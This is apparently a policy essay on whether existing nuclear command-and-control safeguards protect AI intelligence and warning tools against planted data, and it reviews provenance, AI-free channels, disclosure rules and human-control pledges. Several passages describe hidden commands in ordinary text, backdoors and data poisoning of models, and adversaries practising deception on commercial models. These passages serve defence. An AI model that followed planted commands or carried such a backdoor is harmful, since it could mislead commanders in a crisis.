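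## Do existing safeguards cover AI tools?

Nuclear forces already have protections against false data, and engineers designed most of them long before anyone considered giving commanders language models. If these protections can stop planted data with small adjustments, the problem is an extension of the old cyber risk. The case for calling it a new kind of vulnerability is stronger if the protections leave gaps that only new measures can fill.

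### Six old safeguards

Network isolation keeps outsiders from altering data inside a closed system or seeing whether an attack has worked, but it does not stop a fake that staff bring in with the day's reporting. Defenders can convert incoming documents to plain text, which removes hidden code but not commands written in ordinary sentences. They can also run the tool that reads outside material on a separate machine from the one that holds nuclear plans. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) reports that participants at a February 2025 workshop suggested air gaps for a different reason, to stop AI agents from spreading into other systems. The Pentagon's plan to connect its conventional networks with NC3 would make either kind of isolation harder to maintain.

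Message authentication confirms who sent a message and that nobody changed it on the way. In a common version, the sender's computer combines the message with a secret key to produce a short code, and the receiver's computer repeats the calculation. If the codes differ, someone altered the message or the sender did not have the key. But a valid code does not show that the content is true. In June 1980 NORAD's own equipment produced the false warnings, so it would probably have attached valid codes to them. If an intelligence centre sent the commander a summary based on the fake video, that summary would also have a valid code.

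Supplier checks can find tampered parts and malicious code in the ordinary software around a model, but the model itself is harder to check. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* warns that the opacity of large models may let a backdoor go unnoticed. A buyer can demand a list of a large language model's training data, but nobody can read all of that text, and a few hundred planted documents may be enough to corrupt the model.

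Testing software requires knowing the right answer. Engineers have recordings of many missile launches but none of a large nuclear attack, so they have to simulate one. Klare and Liang, in the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024), warn that a model trained on thousands of simulated surprise attacks may learn patterns that exist only in the simulations. It might classify a conventional strike, or a single nuclear explosion meant as a demonstration, as the start of an all-out assault. Tests based on the same simulations would not reveal the error.

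Two-person rules protect against a rogue or compromised insider, but two honest officers who read the same false summary will probably agree. The second officer would have to start from the original reports to catch planted data. No two-person rule applies to an American president's own decision.

Independent sensors are the best protection for missile warning, as long as officers compare the satellite and radar data before the two are combined. For the fake video, an analyst could look for corroboration, such as an intercepted order or a satellite image of the garrison, but no publicly known rule requires two kinds of evidence to agree before a report like this reaches a nuclear commander.

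| Safeguard | Carries over | Needs change | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network isolation | Blocks remote tampering and hides the results from the attacker | Clean incoming material and keep it away from sensitive tools | A reliable way to remove commands written in ordinary sentences |
| Message authentication | Confirms the sender and detects alterations | Attach codes at the original source as well as at each later sender | A check on whether the content is true |
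| Supplier checks | Find tampered parts and conventional code | Cover training data and model updates | A way to certify that a model has no backdoor |
| Software testing | Works for rule-based software and for fixed limits on an agent's actions | Repeat tests after every change, with attackers who adapt | An agreed standard for passing, and data from real attacks |
| Two-person rules | Stop one person from arming or launching a weapon | Give the second person the original evidence | A second person's consent to the president's decision |
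| Independent sensors | Confirm or contradict a missile warning | Keep the data separate until officers have compared it | An equivalent for intelligence reports |

The old safeguards protect equipment and communication lines much better than they check content, which has always been left to people. About half of the gaps in the "missing" column are older than modern AI. Authentication could never detect a sincere mistake, presidents have long had sole authority, and intelligence has never had a rule as strict as dual phenomenology. The other gaps, in removing hidden commands, certifying models and setting a standard for passing, come mainly from how trained models work.

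### Provenance records

Provenance extends authentication back to the moment a sensor or camera recorded the data. In the usual design, the camera or satellite computes a hash, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters even one pixel. The device signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone who has the matching public key can check the signature. Each program that later crops, sharpens or translates the material adds its own signed entry. An analyst could then see which satellite took an image and when, which ground station received it, and which program sharpened it. If the image no longer matches its record, someone has changed it without adding an entry.

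Signing data would be useful for a military's own sensors, because altering the pixels of a satellite image on its way to an analyst would invalidate the signature. A signed label marking data as simulated might also have prevented the false alarm of November 1979 if the displays had checked for it, because the label would have travelled with the data even along a path that the engineers did not understand.

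A signature does not show that a scene is real. A satellite will correctly sign its picture of a dummy launcher, and a camera with a valid key can film a deepfake playing on a screen. Most video on the open internet has no provenance record, so staff who discarded everything unsigned would lose much genuine evidence. Checking signatures therefore helps mainly with material from sources that already use them.

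A signature on a video does not carry over to an AI tool's summary of it, because the summary is new text. The tool would have to link each sentence of the summary to its sources and list what it left out. A person or separate software would also have to check the links, since language models sometimes cite documents that do not support their claims.

In the opening example, such a record could have shown the commander that the sentence about the defence minister rested on one unsigned video from the internet. It could not have shown that the video was fake, but the commander would have known what to ask the staff to check.

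### A warning channel without AI

Another option is to keep one route from the sensors to the officers free of trained models. Satellite and radar data would pass through simple, rule-based software to a separate display, and officers would compare that display with the AI tool's assessment before alerting anyone more senior. SAC adopted a similar practice after the false alarms of June 1980.

Klare and Liang come close to this idea but do not propose a separate channel. They want the modernised NC3 system to reproduce the old one's layers of human oversight, with better security but no unnecessary new software functions. They also recommend separating early warning from the systems that authorise a launch, so that a person must carry the result from one to the other. In July 2026 Kimball similarly proposed physically disconnecting AI-assisted warning from launch authority.

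Separating warning systems from launch systems would prevent a false alarm from launching weapons automatically. It would do much less against deception, because the person between the two systems could unknowingly pass on a false result. A channel that doesn't use AI would give that person something to check the result against.

The channel would be expensive to maintain because the military would have to support two sets of software and train crews on both. The simpler software might also miss stealthy missiles that newer software can detect. Officers would need a rule for handling conflicting results. If the AI tool reported an attack and the simple display showed nothing, either false data had triggered the tool's report or the display had missed a real missile. Waiting for the radars would be the safest response in most cases, but a government that planned to launch on warning might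 think it had no time to wait.

A fully AI-free satellite channel may also be getting harder to build. SciTec's new software for American warning satellites uses machine learning throughout, so such a channel would require running the older processing software, or a new rule-based program, alongside it.

For intelligence, the equivalent would be a team that read the original reports without AI. Militaries are adopting AI because they collect far more than such a team could read, but the team could still examine the few items that would change a nuclear alert level or a recommendation to the president. In a crisis, the video of the defence minister would probably be one of those items.

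### Disclosing the use of AI

Shanahan wants American leaders to require explicit disclosure whenever staff use generative AI in an assessment that supports the development of nuclear options. He also wants the military to map how AI in conventional systems could influence nuclear decisions, from the most likely routes to the most dangerous, and to give the results to senior civilian and military leaders. He wants this work done in advance because there may be no time during a crisis to ask how AI shaped the intelligence.

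Disclosure takes little effort and can begin with the tools that staff already use. It also addresses a gap in human-control rules, under which a leader may not know there is a machine's work to question. The phrase "supports the development of nuclear options" is the weak point, because an analyst who writes a routine report on conventional forces may not know that a nuclear planner will quote it a month later. A disclosure rule would therefore have to cover intelligence reports generally, and every later document would have to repeat the label.

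If most reports then carried the same label, readers would soon ignore it. Labels could become that common quickly, because the Pentagon's staff already use generative AI widely. A label would be more useful if it described what the model did, since an officer should worry much less about a model that corrected the grammar than about one that chose which reports to include.

### Lin's six criteria

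A government could avoid the uses where deception would do most harm, instead of adding protections to every tool. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin gives six conditions that make an AI application less risky. An application that meets more of them is more likely to make sense, but he does not combine them into a score because they measure different things. The table applies the conditions to software that predicts which part of a missile will fail and to the summariser from the opening example. Lin discusses this kind of predictive maintenance, but the judgements about the summariser are illustrative.

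| Condition | Predicting failed parts | The commander's summariser |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes do little harm | Usually | No |
| Companies are developing something similar | Yes | Yes |
| People have time to review the output | Yes | In a slow crisis |
| There is a clear truth to test it against | Yes, since the part fails or does not | Sometimes, but perhaps days later |
| The work can continue without the AI | Yes | Only if staff still read original reports |
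| Something independent can limit the worst failure | Yes, through normal inspections | Only if separate evidence is available |

The criteria explain why most specialists are relaxed about AI in maintenance, and they show designers what to improve. For example, a summariser becomes safer if staff regularly practise working without it, or if no change in alert level can rest on its output alone.

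None of the six conditions directly addresses whether an adversary can choose what the tool reads. Two tools can therefore meet the same conditions but differ greatly in how exposed they are to planted data. Software that reads only vibration data from an engine is hard for a foreign government to reach, while anyone can publish text that a summariser might find. The condition about commercial development may even make this risk worse. Lin argues that a commercial product comes with years of experience, but an adversary can also buy the product and practise deceiving it. Lin's list covers AI risk in general, so a government worried about planted data would need to add a question about who controls the inputs.

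### Independent reviews and a missing standard

About 30 people from government, universities, think tanks and funding bodies met at the February 2025 workshop, and they knew of no process or metrics for judging proposals to put more AI into NC3. The Federation of American Scientists reports that there was no known American guidance on the subject either. The meeting was unclassified, so classified guidance may have existed. A year later, experts at a follow-up meeting still saw "significant space for policy intervention", according to the federation's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026).

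Workshop participants placed early warning among the lower-risk uses of AI, at least for rule-based software that combines data from several sources. The federation's memo on risk assessment treats AI in early warning as a high-stakes use. Each judgement is reasonable for a different kind of software, but without a standard, an official who saw only the words "AI for early warning" in a proposal could not tell which one applied.

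The memo proposes a standard framework that five defence and energy bodies, including STRATCOM, DARPA and the agency that maintains US warheads, would write together. STRATCOM and the Pentagon's chief AI office would then apply it. Testers would measure how often a model invents information when given data like that used in service. They would also test the tool with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure, and red teams would attack the tool and its operators together. Testing both is important for planted data because a fake succeeds only when a person believes the tool's output.

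The proposal has two weaknesses. Its red teams would use "a range of known attacks", but newer attacks can defeat models that resisted older ones. STRATCOM would also be judging tools that it wants to use. A fellow in a part-time policy programme wrote the memo, and there is no public sign that the Pentagon has adopted the framework.

Williams's proposal for fail-safe reviews deals better with the second weakness. A fail-safe review is a periodic, independent examination of nuclear and related systems for ways they could lead to accidental, mistaken or unauthorised nuclear use. The United States held one in the early 1990s, and Congress ordered another in 2021. Williams wants every nuclear-armed state to hold reviews that take account of AI, which may have invalidated the assumptions behind earlier ones. Unlike most of the other safeguards, which cover only NC3, these reviews also cover "related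 systems", so reviewers could trace how a false report might pass from an intelligence tool to a nuclear commander.

A review would have to treat planted data as a separate case, because reviewers looking for unauthorised launches would concentrate on stolen codes and disloyal officers. A deceived president could give a fully authorised order, and every crew that carried it out would be following the rules. Reviews held several years apart would also miss most updates to a commercial model. Regular tests under something like the federation's framework could cover the time between reviews, and the reviewers could check whether those tests were conducted honestly.

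The Arms Control Association, the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab and the European Leadership Network are trying to turn such ideas into specific rules through a joint project called Firebreaks. The European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks* describes earlier recommendations as "tentative and scattershot". The partners plan to produce a menu of specific measures, try them in tabletop exercises based on the American system, and then ask experts on other nuclear-armed states whether the measures would work there. If the organisers include planted data, the exercises could provide some of the missing evidence about which safeguards help people notice a deception.

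The Federation of American Scientists also recommends comparing any AI proposal with ways to get the same benefit without AI. Supporters often say AI will give a president more time to decide, but a change in doctrine could do that too. Lin points out that a country without vulnerable land-based missiles would have no need to launch on warning, though he takes no position on whether the United States should give them up. Leaders who could safely wait would have hours or days to expose a fake, with or without AI.

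### What pledges of human control cover

Governments have mostly responded to AI in nuclear systems by promising human control. These promises cover different stages of a nuclear decision, and how much each could help against false information depends on the stage it covers.

When Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". AI Frontiers argues that this was easy to agree on because neither leader would ever have considered the alternative. The promise is still useful because it rules out a system that launches by itself on false data. But a president who made the decision after being completely deceived by an AI summary would still be keeping the promise.

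In 2024, the US Congress stated in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025 that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". This principle protects the steps that carry out the president's decision, but false information does its damage before the president decides.

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee went further in its draft of the act for fiscal 2027. The draft would categorically ban AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). It leaves out the ban on AI in nuclear targeting that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill. Congress had not settled the final text by late October, when the Center for American Progress was still urging it, in *Congress Should Put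 Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, to include strong protections.

The draft's general rules for military AI and autonomous weapons are more relevant to planted data than its nuclear ban is. Testers would have to show that systems work "against adaptive adversaries", which is close to the kind of test that AI warning tools lack. The military would record the data and logic behind target selection and keep a central collection of failures and near misses. Some of these rules might not apply to a summariser, because it doesn't select targets. The office that would oversee the testing faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

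Reports to the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty contain broader promises. Kimball quotes the Russian report as saying that human involvement and judgement "play a decisive role" in nuclear weapons matters. The United States promised to keep a human in the loop for "informing and executing" the president's decisions. "Informing" could cover the warning and intelligence that reach a president, which would make this the most relevant national pledge. But Lin points out that it is unclear whether "the loop" includes the assessment of early-warning data. Even if it does, an officer could satisfy the promise by reading a false AI summary and passing it on.

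On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), which demanded human control and oversight of all nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems, including those that use AI. It also urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies putting this into practice. Such resolutions are not legally binding, and even this wording would not cover intelligence tools outside NC3.

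The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations lists the votes against as Russia, the United States, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained, so none of the nine nuclear-armed states voted in favour. Several of them had already endorsed human control, so they may have objected to other parts of the text, which begins by describing total nuclear disarmament as the only absolute guarantee against nuclear weapons. *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2026), from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, presents the resolution as a platform for further talks, but these can achieve little unless some nuclear-armed states take part.

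Pledges of human control require a person to decide whether to use nuclear weapons but don't restrict what information that person may rely on, so they barely address false inputs. Kimball (2026) adds in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that the principle still has no agreed definitions and no means of holding anyone to it. To address inputs, a government could pledge, for example, that nobody will advise a leader to use nuclear weapons on the basis of a warning unless an officer has confirmed the warning with data that no AI model has processed.

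### Restraint without verification

Lin doubts that states could make a reliable treaty on any of this. Under earlier arms control agreements, states could use satellites to count missile silos and watch submarines under construction. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes a harder case from the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Two Soviet missiles looked the same from outside, but the treaty banned only one, so inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off.

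Software has no comparable physical sign. An inspector who visited a command centre would have to examine the code running on its computers, and Lin thinks a determined government could easily disguise what the code was for. Nuclear-armed states are unlikely to allow such an inspection anyway, because it would show a rival how to attack the system. Lin concludes that limits on AI in nuclear command would be "fundamentally unverifiable", and that states would not give up useful technology in return for a promise they could not check.

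This is a strong argument against relying on a treaty to limit AI that threatens another country's forces, but it is weaker for planted data. A state gains from protecting its own tools from deception even if its rivals do nothing, just as it gains from fixing a faulty radar. It can keep an AI-free channel or label AI-written reports without verifying anything abroad. Lin also recommends this kind of self-restraint for the risks that a state's own AI creates.

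Despite this self-interest, a military that fears falling behind may adopt a tool before testing it properly, and other countries would share the consequences if that tool treated fake data as real. The United States therefore has an interest in how well Russia and China protect their warning systems, and they have the same interest in the American one.

Kimball wants military officials from nuclear-armed states to report regularly on the AI they use in nuclear operations and how they limit the risks, with independent audits of their practices. Such measures are called confidence-building measures because they reduce risk through openness instead of agreed limits. They would not meet Lin's standard of proof, since a government could leave its worst problems out of a report, but they could spread good practice and correct some false fears, such as a belief that a rival has connected its warning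 computers directly to its missiles.

Disclosing too much about an AI tool would help an attacker. If a government named the model behind an intelligence tool, a foreign service would know which model to practise attacks on, and a list of the model's known failures would help even more. Governments could describe their procedures instead, such as how often they test with adaptive attackers or which decisions require evidence from outside the AI tool. Officers from both sides could question one another about these procedures without revealing how the software works. Kimball writes that the nuclear-armed states have so far held no sustained discussions on how each would put human control into practice.
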